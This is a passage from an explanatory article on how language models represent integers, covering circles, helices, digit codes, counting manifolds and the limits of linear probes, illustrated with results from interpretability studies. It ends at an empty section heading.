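The magnitude directions in pretrained models give an integer's approximate size. The best probe on Mistral-7B had a median error of 2.3 percent, or about 3 or 4 for a number like 150. Yet *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gets 98 percent of sums of two numbers below 100 exactly right. The activations must therefore contain more precise information about an integer than its approximate size, and much of it seems to lie on circles and other curves.

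### Why one straight line is not enough

The vector for 570 varies with the surrounding text. Suppose this noise has standard deviation σ along a magnitude direction. If neighbouring integers are 4σ apart, rounding to the nearest integer gives the right answer about 95 percent of the time. At that spacing, the line for the integers from 0 to 999 would be almost 4,000σ long, and the vectors at its far end would be far larger than everything else in the residual stream. A logarithmic scale puts large neighbouring integers even closer together.

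Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, make this argument for counts up to about 150. They add that normalisation makes the problem worse, because a straight line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin. If 1,000 integers share those 180 degrees, neighbours are on average less than 0.2 degrees apart.

Fourier features represent an integer using several periods, much as a clock shows the time using two hands. The hour hand alone determines the time, but it moves only half a degree per minute, which is hard to see. The minute hand moves 6 degrees per minute but repeats every hour. A network can similarly combine long periods, which separate distant integers, with short periods, which separate neighboring ones.

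### 17 and 18 on four circles

A Fourier feature places the integer n at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

on a circle, where T is the period. After T steps the point is back where it started, so its position depends only on the residue class of n, meaning its remainder after division by T. Inside a network, the two coordinates are multiples of two directions in activation space, and the circle lies in the plane that those directions span.

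The periods that matter most for integers are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Two integers that differ by d are 2|sin(πd/T)| apart on a circle of radius 1, which gives these distances between 17 and 18:

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle of 17 | Point for 17 | Point for 18 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | 1.18 |
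| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | (0.48, 0.88) | (0.43, 0.90) | 0.06 |

The full vector for 17 is

(−1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88)

and its distance from the vector for 18 is 2.40. (With period 2, the sine is always zero, so this "circle" is really a single direction with the odd integers at one end and the even ones at the other.)

In principle, the period-100 circle alone identifies every integer from 0 to 99, so the smaller circles add no new information. It is an open question why models have them anyway, according to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a study of how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers on such circles. The researchers suspect that positions on large circles are imprecise, so information about whether a number is odd helps distinguish 17 from 16 and 18. The smaller circles increase the gap between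 17 and 18 about 40-fold, which fits this explanation.

When the four circles are combined, distance no longer follows numerical order. If the circles are equal in size, 17 is 2.00 from 67 but 2.40 from 18. Its closest neighbours are 7 and 27, at 0.62, because they differ from it only on the circle with the longest period. If a network used this code with equal circles, noise would most often cause errors of exactly 10. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, circles with longer periods are larger.

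### Fourier components in GPT-2-XL

Researchers first found circular codes for integers in 2022, in small transformers trained on modular addition, where the answer wraps around like the hours on a clock. Zhou, Fu and colleagues reported periodic structure in models trained on ordinary text and doing ordinary addition, which does not wrap around (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024).

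Their main model was GPT-2-XL, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7 percent of new questions correctly. They split what its later layers contributed to the answer into waves of different periods. Apart from long waves, the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The token embeddings of the numbers had peaks at the same periods. A period of 2.5 puts the integers on the same five points as a period of 5, but each step covers 144 degrees rather than 72, so on a circle of radius 1, consecutive integers are 1.90 apart rather than 1.18.

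Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needed these waves by removing either the long waves or the short ones, divided at a period of about 10.4. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Waves removed from | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Without the long waves from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without the short waves from attention, the errors were smaller than 6. The long waves therefore supply the answer's rough size, and the short waves supply its last digit.

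The researchers also trained GPT-2-XL on the same task from random weights. It reached 94.4 percent accuracy, its wrong answers were often off by one, and it had no peaks at short periods. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached 54 percent from random weights but 100 percent in all five runs when it started with frozen embeddings from the pretrained model. This shows that pretrained embeddings contain something useful for addition, but it may not be the circles, because the embeddings also carry everything else learned in pretraining.

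Errors in larger models are also consistent with representing integers on circles. When GPT-J was given four worked examples, 93 percent of its wrong answers to addition problems were off by a multiple of 10, compared with 73 percent for Phi-2, 87 percent for PaLM-2, and 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But forgetting a carry in digit-by-digit addition also gives an answer that is off by 10, so the errors alone don't establish that a model uses circles.

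*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, weakens part of the 2024 evidence. It reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, although a linear probe could read the residue classes in only some of them. Even a list of how often each number occurs in text has these peaks, presumably because round numbers are common. A peak in the embeddings is therefore poor evidence of a usable circle. The experiments that removed waves from GPT-2-XL do not depend on inferring a circle from a peak.

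### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed instead that each decimal digit has its own circle with ten positions. The units circle is the same as the period-10 circle above. The tens circle differs from the period-100 circle, on which each successive integer moves the point by 3.6 degrees. All the integers from 10 to 19 share one point on the tens circle, and the position jumps by 36 degrees at 20.

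They fed the integers up to 2,000 to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and recorded the activation h at the last token. For each digit, they fitted a linear map from h to two coordinates, with the digit's point on the circle as the target, and converted the angle of the output back into a digit. On 200 held-out numbers, this recovered all of a number's digits 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. Mistral uses one token per digit, so its activation at the last digit must also encode the earlier ones.

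A single circle with 2,000 positions recovered the number less than 1 percent of the time. Comparing it with digit circles is uneven, because neighbours are only 0.003 apart on the single circle and 0.62 apart on a digit circle. Changing the base is a better control, since digits in base 9 or 11 are about as coarse as decimal ones, yet accuracy in other bases was typically no higher than 20 percent. Base 5 did better than most, but still far worse than base 10.

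Llama-3-8B's mistakes had the same decimal pattern. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80 percent of its errors were in a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. Levy and Geva also asked it to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94 percent of the time when the units differed, 97 percent when the tens differed and 92 percent when the hundreds differed. A model that compared positions along a magnitude direction should be much less accurate at comparing 121 with 122 than 121 with 221.

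They attribute this to resistance to noise. An error of 1 percent in the value turns 120 into 121, but an error of 1 percent in each digit is too small to change any of them, so the network can in effect round the errors away.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the digit circles by moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to it, ignoring any carry. After this change to the tens digit of 375, the prompt "375 + 0 =" should produce 325. Llama gave the exact result in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and 47 to 50 percent of its answers were close to it. A comparable intervention along a single line produced the intended number less than 1 percent of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the output, but the low rate of exact results could mean that Llama also holds other copies of the number. Levy and Geva acknowledge this possibility, and also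 suggest that some of the information may already have moved to other positions before they intervened at layer 3.

### The helix

A line distinguishes 17 from 117, while circles of the periods above cannot. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two by modelling the vector for an integer a as

h(a) = C B(a)

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), ..., cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

where B(a) has nine entries, one for the line and two for each of the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C has nine columns, each of which is a direction in activation space, and the first is a magnitude direction. With a single circle, the integers would climb a corkscrew, or helix, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix. For 17, B(a) is the list of eight numbers from earlier with a 17 in front.

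They fitted this formula to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using only the integers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation jumps at 100, so three-digit integers seem to have a different layout. The period of 100 is the least well supported of the four. They chose it partly because people count in tens, and a circle that goes round once over the range is hard to distinguish from any other smooth curve.

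To check the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum such as a′ + b and replaced the vector at a′ with the fitted vector for another number a. If the fit contains what the model uses, the logit for a + b should rise. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for six tasks, as a percentage of the rise that the real vector for a produces. "PCA" means the nine main components of the real vector, and "polynomial" means a fit with the powers of a from 1 to 9.

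| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 37 | 74 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 39 | 83 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 83 | 96 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 62 | 85 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113 | 114 | 90 | 102 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68 | 65 | 44 | 71 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does almost as well as the real vector. The circles supply most of the effect, and adding the line raises it only from 82 to 86 percent for addition. The polynomial, which contains the line and many smooth curves, does less than half as well. This suggests that the model needs the fast changes from one integer to the next, which a smooth curve cannot reproduce.

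A fit with nine numbers could overfit, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the integers in random order. The shuffled helix had no effect on the model's answers, which is good evidence against overfitting. But on three of the six tasks, the original helix did worse than nine principal components, so it leaves out something the model uses on those tasks. In rounded division, where the answer depends more on rough size, the polynomial did just as well as the helix.

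The researchers conjecture that models rely on circles because circles are more accurate, much as people add with decimal digits instead of slide rules. In preliminary tests, GPT-J's magnitude direction was noisy enough that adding numbers by their position on that line would have been considerably less accurate.

### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues studied integers that never appear in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, can predict line breaks in documents with a fixed line width. To do so, it has to track the number of characters since the last line break, although it receives tokens rather than characters.

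A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. However, the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, with 95 percent of their variance in a six-dimensional subspace. A probe can combine all six dimensions to recover a count, so its success does not show that the counts lie along a single magnitude direction.

The researchers explain the curve as a compromise. A single dimension packs the counts too tightly, and a separate dimension for each count would use up 150 of them. The gain from bending can be worked out if each count has a vector no longer than 1:

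| Layout of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three equal circles, periods 150, 75 and 50 | 6 | 0.090 |
| A separate perpendicular direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

A parity circle would push neighbours apart far more easily, so distance between neighbours isn't the only consideration. In Gurnee and colleagues' model of the trade-off, nearby counts should have similar vectors and distant counts should have perpendicular ones. This is easy in 150 dimensions but impossible in six, so the curve can only approximate it. The approximation has ripples, meaning that as two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again.

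Their simplest example arranges the counts in a closed loop and squeezes it into five dimensions. The best five dimensions turn out to be a constant and two circles, one that goes round once over the whole loop and one that goes round twice. If all five have equal weight, the similarity of counts that are d apart is

(1 + 2 cos(2πd/150) + 2 cos(4πd/150)) / 5

With 150 counts in 5 dimensions, the similarity between the vectors for two counts d apart starts at 1, reaches zero at d = 30, drops to −0.25 at about d = 44 and rises to 0.2 at d = 75. In general, with N counts and an odd number D of dimensions, the similarity first reaches zero at d = N/D. Increasing the dimensions from 5 to 15 would therefore narrow the range of confusable counts from 30 to 10.

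The slow circles suit line wrapping, which requires only a rough position in the line. Classifiers that read the count from Haiku's early layers were typically off by 5. Addition requires an exact answer, and the models that add have the fast circles of period 2, 5 and 10.

A curve also makes some comparisons easier. A linear map can only stretch or flip a line, but it can rotate a curve in several dimensions. Some of Haiku's attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to align it, slightly shifted, with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product of the two is then largest when the count is just short of the width. If the count and width were each represented by a single number, their product would grow with both and have no peak where they match.

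The curve affects what Haiku writes. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 with the average vector for another count. Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* follows up the study in models with public weights. It also reports features that respond most strongly to a middle range of positions, which no single magnitude direction would produce.

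### When a circle is a single feature

Any circle has two coordinates, so one could describe it as two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues propose a test for when this description is a poor one. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
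- The feature is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, and in one of them b is constant. Their example is a one-hot code for breeds of dog, in which each breed has its own coordinate.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can express it as independent coordinates or as a mixture. A circle is irreducible. On the period-10 circle, a cosine of −0.31 leaves only two possible sines, 0.95 and −0.95, so the coordinates are far from independent, and rotating the circle does not change this. The circle is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, so the line cannot contain a large share of the integers.

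Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one part from the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around some line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

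Engels and colleagues applied the scores to groups of related vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the circles for weekdays, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The scores are purely statistical, so they checked separately whether models use the circles. On questions such as "Two days from Monday is", moving Mistral-7B's early-layer vector to another weekday's point on the circle had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole vector.

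The definition gives different results for different integer codes. If the integers from 0 to 99 are equally common, the tens digit and the units digit are independent, so Levy and Geva's code reduces to separate circles, one per digit. The circles of period 10 and 100 are not independent, because a number's position on the period-100 circle determines its position on the period-10 circle. The circles of period 2 and 5 are independent, because knowing whether a number is odd doesn't help predict its remainder after division by 5.

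An irreducible circle can still meet Olah's two criteria for linearity, addition and scaling. It lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, and a linear function can recover its cosine and sine. It is non-linear only in the sense that a single direction cannot represent it. In his note for Anthropic, Olah suggests that points between the named values would be evidence of one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found such points in Mistral-7B, where "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday.

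Scaling a vector affects the line and the circles of a helix differently. Halving the vector for 17 changes the value on the line to 8.5. The angle on every circle stays the same, so the circles still encode 17, but at half the intensity.

### Zero and negative integers on circles

Zero is an ordinary point on a circle. Its cosine is 1 and its sine is 0, so it sits at (1, 0) on every circle. A vector at the origin would mean that the network had written nothing. The vectors for all integers have the same length, which is 2 on four circles of radius 1. Normalisation therefore divides them all by the same number and loses no information about the integer, whereas on a line through the origin it leaves only the sign.

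Even when integers lie on circles, their representation needs a constant offset for a linear readout to separate them from "no number". The points for the integers 0 to 99 on the four circles average to the origin, which represents "no number". The value of p · h + c at the origin is therefore the average of its values at the integers, so it can't be negative there and positive for every integer. Adding an offset perpendicular to the circles moves them away from the origin, which makes the separation possible. The weekday circle in GPT-2 has this form. Engels and colleagues found that its radius grows along a third direction, so the whole shape is a cone with its tip at zero intensity.

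Negation reflects a circle, because

cos(−θ) = cos θ and sin(−θ) = −sin θ

On the period-10 circle, 3 is at (−0.31, 0.95) and −3 is at (−0.31, −0.95). A network can negate an integer with one matrix that flips the sign of the sine, the second coordinate. This correctly leaves 0 in place, but it also leaves 5 in place, because 5 and −5 have the same remainder after division by 10.

On the circle with period 10, −3 and 7 share a point. On all four circles together, −3 coincides with 97, and −30, the answer to 16 − 46, coincides with 70. Circles of these periods therefore cannot encode the sign, so it has to come from elsewhere. The line in a helix could supply it, because −30 and 70 are 100 steps apart along the magnitude direction, far enough for even a noisy reading to separate them. Alternatively, a model could combine a sign direction with circles for |n|, as in written notation, and −3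 would then share its point with 3 instead of 7. None of the experiments on circles included a negative integer. Kantamneni and Tegmark's subtraction task, for example, used only values of a from 23 upwards.

To work out whether the next word fits on the line, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to determine the sign of a difference. If i characters remain and the word has j, the word fits unless i − j is negative. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's late layers represent i and j along gently curved lines in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When these representations are added, a flat boundary can separate the pairs that fit from those that don't. In real text, a boundary in just three dimensions scored a place with a line break above one without in 91 percent of comparisons.

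## What a linear probe shows

A probe can fail to recover a number that the activations contain, or recover one that the network never computed. The risk of each error depends on the probe's formula and how the researcher tests the probe.

### Five formulas for reading a number

Researchers have used at least five formulas to read an integer, or one of its digits, from an activation vector h:

| Probe | Formula | Fails when |
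|---|---|---|
| Value | n̂ = w · h + c | integers lie on circles or on a logarithmic scale |
| Logarithm | n̂ = exp(w · h + c) − 1 | integers lie on circles or are evenly spaced over a wide range |
| One class per digit | the digit i with the largest w_i · h | a digit is missing from the training examples |
| Circular | digit = 10θ/2π, where θ is the angle of the point (w₁ · h, w₂ · h) | the circle's centre is not at the origin |
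| Sinusoidal | the integer n with the largest s(n) · M h | the integers do not follow waves |

In the sinusoidal probe, s(n) is a list of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies, and the fitted matrix M maps h to a weight for each sine and cosine.

Only the first two formulas have an intercept, c. If the network adds the same vector b to its representation of every number, the dot product w · h includes the constant w · b, which c can cancel. In the logarithmic probe, this constant is inside the exponential, so an uncancelled constant of 0.1 would make n̂ + 1 about 10 percent too large.

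An offset b can help the probe with one class per digit because it adds w_i · b to the score of digit i, in effect giving each digit its own intercept. Without an offset, the probe would predict the same digit for every positive digit stored as n v, like the bias-free networks described earlier.

An offset can also make a circular probe fail. Suppose a circle of radius 1 has its centre at (2, 0) instead of the origin. Every point on it is then within 30 degrees of the horizontal axis, so the angle no longer covers all ten digits. Choosing w₁ and w₂ perpendicular to b avoids this, unless b lies in the plane of the circle. In the sinusoidal probe, M can cancel an offset in the same way.

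A linear probe with a bias term may work equally well whether or not the network's activations include a constant offset. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network distinguishes zero from "no number". To test that, a researcher would have to include inputs without numbers.

### Exact integers from the embedding table

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compares the two regression probes with the sinusoidal one. It uses the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which all have one token for each of these integers.

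The researchers fitted each probe to 950 integers and tested it on the other 50, repeating this 20 times so that every integer was tested once. For each test integer, the probe had to choose among all 1,000 integers. A classifier with a separate weight vector for each integer could not pass this test, because it would have no vector for an integer missing from training. The sinusoidal probe can construct the vector for a missing integer, such as 570, from waves fitted to other integers.

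The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect for most of the models and did better than both regressions. In the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, it missed only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6 percent. Of these, 0 and 999 are the ends of the range, where a held-out integer has neighbours on only one side. Accuracy was zero when the researchers replaced the embeddings with random vectors or shuffled them among the integers.

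A language model could have both a magnitude direction for a number's approximate size and waves for its exact value, as in the helix. Zhu and colleagues' finding that language models encode numbers linearly may therefore be compatible with the results of Kadlčík and colleagues, who say that their results contradict it.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception, as its embeddings show little of the wave pattern. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on it, although the model got only 0.05 percent of additions and 0.37 percent of subtractions wrong. A probe may therefore fail because the network encodes numbers differently.

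The researchers also checked whether models make mistakes on the numbers that the probe misreads. In the small Llama model, 4.6 percent of addition errors involved such a number. Only one misread number, 4, could occur in these additions, and it appears in about 0.4 percent of the possible pairs, so errors involved it over ten times as often as expected. In subtraction, 0.39 percent of errors involved misread numbers, which appear in about 0.6 percent of pairs. The connection is therefore weak in this model.

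### One code across layers and texts

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* applied sinusoidal probes to the inner layers of six models from the same three families. The researchers added a version in which each component of s(n) is a single wave,

s_j(n) = a_j sin(f_j n + φ_j)

with an amplitude, frequency and phase that the fitting determines.

The numbers came from about 700,000 passages. More than four fifths of the passages were mathematical and reasoning questions, and the rest included recipes, medical codes and legal dates. No number in the test passages appeared in the training passages. Both sinusoidal probes recovered more than 80 percent of the numbers in all but two cases, and more than 90 percent in most. The weak results were mainly in the first and last layers.

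A probe fitted to one middle layer of the smallest Llama model also worked on the other layers, except the first and last. Probes fitted to all layers but one were close to 100 percent accurate on the omitted layer when it was a middle one. Probes fitted to ordinary text also worked on artificial sums, but those fitted to artificial sums did poorly on ordinary text. This is a reason to be cautious about the many studies that probe only a fixed question format.

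To compare model families, the researchers used the embeddings of eight models. Distances between integers matched better across models than distances between 1,000 random word pieces did. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The researchers chose 63 because it was the highest number with perfect agreement, but such a large overlap would still be extremely unlikely by chance. The models share an arrangement of integers, but a probe fitted to one model may not work on another.

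The probe may get zero wrong even when the network represents it correctly. The researchers also fitted the probe to weekdays and months, numbered from zero, leaving out one item at a time. In all six models it identified 6 of 7 weekdays and 11 of 12 months. It always missed Monday and January, and when the researchers reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead. They suspect that the formula causes these errors, because at n = 0 the frequency f_j drops out, leaving only a_j sin φ_j.

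For longer numbers, the researchers tried to read all the tokens of a number from the activation at its last token. In the smallest Llama model, the sinusoidal probe recovered the second-to-last token 99 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell almost to zero for the fifth token back. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates activations into next-token predictions, recovered number tokens no more than two positions back, with only about 50 percent accuracy. Using TunedLens alone, the researchers would have concluded that the model does not retain most of a long number.

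### The correct answer and the answer the model gives

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B addition problems with two three-digit numbers and recorded its activations at the equals sign. From these activations, one set of probes predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer.

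The model got only about 1 percent of these sums wrong, so the researchers collected enough errors to make up half of a set of 800 questions. They fitted the probes to 70 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. In the last few layers, the circular probe, the probe with one class per digit, and a small neural network all predicted the digit the model wrote with about 92 percent accuracy, and the correct digit with more than 90 percent accuracy. Since the model answered half of the questions wrong, a probe that is 90 percent accurate overall must find the correct digit for at least 80 percent of those wrong answers.

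Linear regression on the digit failed at every layer. This would be expected if the digits lay on a circle, but the test is also strict, since a prediction counts as correct only if it is within 0.5 of the right digit. A regression whose errors had a standard deviation of 1 would roughly order the digits but pass only 38 percent of the time. The circular probe's success is not conclusive either, because the sums ran from 200 to 999, so their first digits covered only eight of the ten positions on the circle, leaving out 0 and 1.

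A probe for the correct answer could be doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where neural-network probes recovered the digits of the two input numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. Probes for the answer did poorly there and became accurate only in later layers, so access to the inputs was not enough for a probe to find the answer. The researchers tentatively conclude that the later activations contain partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probe refines. This seems right, because a small probe might fail to learn addition from 560 examples but still learn the last step of a calculation that the model had nearly finished.

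The researchers then trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. The best were about 95 percent accurate on the balanced questions, where guessing would be 50 percent accurate. At the model's natural error rate of 1 percent, a probe that was 95 percent accurate on both right and wrong answers would raise about five false alarms for every real error. The probes might also be detecting hard questions rather than a conflict between two answers. Comparing them with a classifier given only the two input numbers would help test this.

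Detectors trained on plain sums were still about 85 percent accurate on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model reasoned in free text, the best detector was 72 percent accurate. The linear regression probe found the correct digit only 5 percent of the time in free text, which is worse than random guessing.

### A Fourier spike without readable remainders

These probes use waves that appear as peaks in the Fourier spectrum of the network's number representations. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at period T, called a Fourier spike, does not guarantee that a linear probe can read n mod T, the remainder after dividing n by T.

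Let e(n) be the embedding of n, for N integers starting at 0, and let Φ_T be the total power of the waves with periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on. The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T better than chance.
- However large Φ_T is, there are embeddings for which every linear classifier stays within any chosen margin ε of chance.

The proof of the first part shows that when Φ_T = 0, all the residue classes have the same average vector. A probe fitted by least squares or logistic regression then learns nothing, though another linear rule might still beat chance. Suppose four even integers have the embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd ones have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both classes average zero, yet the rule "positive means even" is right for six of the eight. So a nonzero Φ_T is necessary for a fitted probe to work, but not for every linear classifier. This condition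 requires only some power at these periods, not a visible spike.

For the second part, the researchers write each integer as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts complete periods. They give it a one-dimensional embedding:

e(n) = A r + B m

They illustrate this with T = 10, A = 5 and N = 1,000, so r is the last digit. Some values of e(n) are:

| n | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 35.03 | 66 |
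| 18 | 40.03 | 71 |
| 27 | 35.06 | 97 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |

With B = 0.03, all the integers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40. Nine thresholds separate the ten classes perfectly. With B = 31, the integers ending in 7 range from 35 to 3,104, with integers from the other classes among them.

A linear classifier with ten classes can cut the line into at most ten intervals, one per class. When B is 31, integers with the same last digit are 31 apart. Any long interval therefore contains about equally many integers of each class, and the best possible accuracy is about 11 percent. The power Φ_T is the same for both values of B because it depends only on the average of each class, and changing B shifts all these averages equally.

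The proof itself requires B to be larger than (T − 1)A, which is 45 here. This keeps successive blocks of ten from overlapping and limits accuracy to

1/T + (T − 1)/N

or 10.9 percent. However, a larger B also makes the spike less visible. At B = 50, e(n) is simply 5n, an ordinary number line, and its spectrum has no peak at period 10. At B = 31, the power at period 10 is about 2.6 times that of neighbouring frequencies, so the illustration shows a visible spike that is useless to a linear probe, although it does not meet the proof's condition. The case of B = 50 is informative too, because it shows that a perfect magnitude direction does not allow a linear classifier to read the last digit.

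### Same spikes in a transformer and an LSTM

Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Both models had a few hundred million parameters and used the Llama-3 tokenizer. The researchers fitted linear probes to the embeddings and scored them with Cohen's kappa, here expressed as a percentage:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

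A score of 0 means chance and 100 means perfect. At T = 10, the transformer scored 85, or 87 percent accuracy. The LSTM was at chance, even though it had more Fourier power at that period than the transformer.

The difference is in how the integers within a class scatter around their average. In the LSTM, they scatter much more in some directions than in others, which hides the differences between the class averages. Adding residual connections, which carry a running total from layer to layer as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

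To find out which features of the text matter, the researchers trained the transformer again on altered versions of the data. The spikes were nearly identical each time, but the scores for the last digit were not:

| Training data | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
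| Number sequences swapped between documents | 29 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The random draws preserved the frequency of each number, so frequencies alone are enough to produce spikes. Readable remainders also require information about which words and other numbers occur near each number. Switching the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72.

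When a model learns only addition, the tokenizer affects how well probes can read remainders. The researchers trained transformers from random weights on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, using one token for every three digits. Probes could read the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When the models were trained on sums of three-digit numbers, with a single token for each number and answer, probe accuracy stayed near chance, and the frequencies varied with the optimiser and random seed. A circular probe for the last digit was 84 percent accurate on the nine-digit model and 11 percent on the three-digit one.

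Fu and colleagues explain this by noting that when numbers span several tokens, each token of the answer is the sum of two input tokens and a carry, modulo 1,000, so the model has to learn remainders. Single-token addition never wraps around, so it does not require them. Their explanation fits the small subtraction transformer described earlier, which also had one token per number and whose waves did not have periods of 2, 5 or 10.

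A network can encode a remainder even when a linear probe for it scores low. The transformer scored only 63.5 for remainders after division by 5, an accuracy of 71 percent. But the last digit determines this remainder, so converting the output of the last-digit probe would give the remainder with at least 87 percent accuracy. The direct probe does worse because it has to put integers ending in 2 and 7 into one class, even if their representations lie in different places.

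The small Llama 3 model is a more extreme example. A linear probe on its embeddings predicted an integer's remainder after division by 7 no better than chance, although the sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues recovered almost every integer exactly. The embeddings therefore contain enough information to work out almost every remainder, but a linear function cannot extract it.

### Random networks can pass the test

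The opposite error is to credit training with something an untrained network would also provide. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) studies this in vision models. It uses a known result about random features, which are the outputs of a network with random, untrained weights. A linear combination of enough random features can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input. A linear probe can therefore recover a quantity such as an object's position from a wide, untrained network.

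For this reason, they also measure prediction in the other direction. An ordinary probe predicts the value z from the activation vector h. Reverse predictivity is the share of the variance in h that a linear function of z can predict:

R²_rev = 1 − (variance of h left unexplained by z) / (total variance of h)

Suppose h has 100 entries, each with variance 1. One entry is z, and the other 99 are unrelated to z. An ordinary probe recovers z perfectly from h, but reverse predictivity, the share of h's total variance that z predicts, is only 0.01.

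To test the measure, the researchers drew pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, turned each pair into 256 random cosine waves, and passed these through a small ReLU network. An ordinary probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 features. The researchers also trained the same kind of network to output the two numbers. With 1,024 features, ordinary probes had an R² of 1.00 for both networks, but reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for the trained one. The trained network reached 0.99 only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it, reverse predictivity was 0.78, while the ordinary probe's R² was still 1.00.

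Real vision models fell in between. A probe on the pretrained model DINOv3 recovered the positions of people and animals in drawings with an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the random network's score to 0.66, so much of the pretrained model's apparent advantage came from the probe's settings. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the random one.

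Kutluozen and colleagues note that a low score can also mean that a network represents the quantity along a curve. For the integers from 0 to 99 on the previous section's four circles, with equal radii, a linear function of n predicts only about 8 percent of the variance, even though the vector depends only on n. Using the sines and cosines of n as predictors instead would raise the score to 100 percent. Reverse predictivity therefore tests for a particular layout, and a network can have a low score for n and still represent the integer.

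A language model's activation at a number also contains information about topic, grammar and position, so even a clean magnitude direction may account for only a small share of the variance in activations.

### Controls for probes of integers

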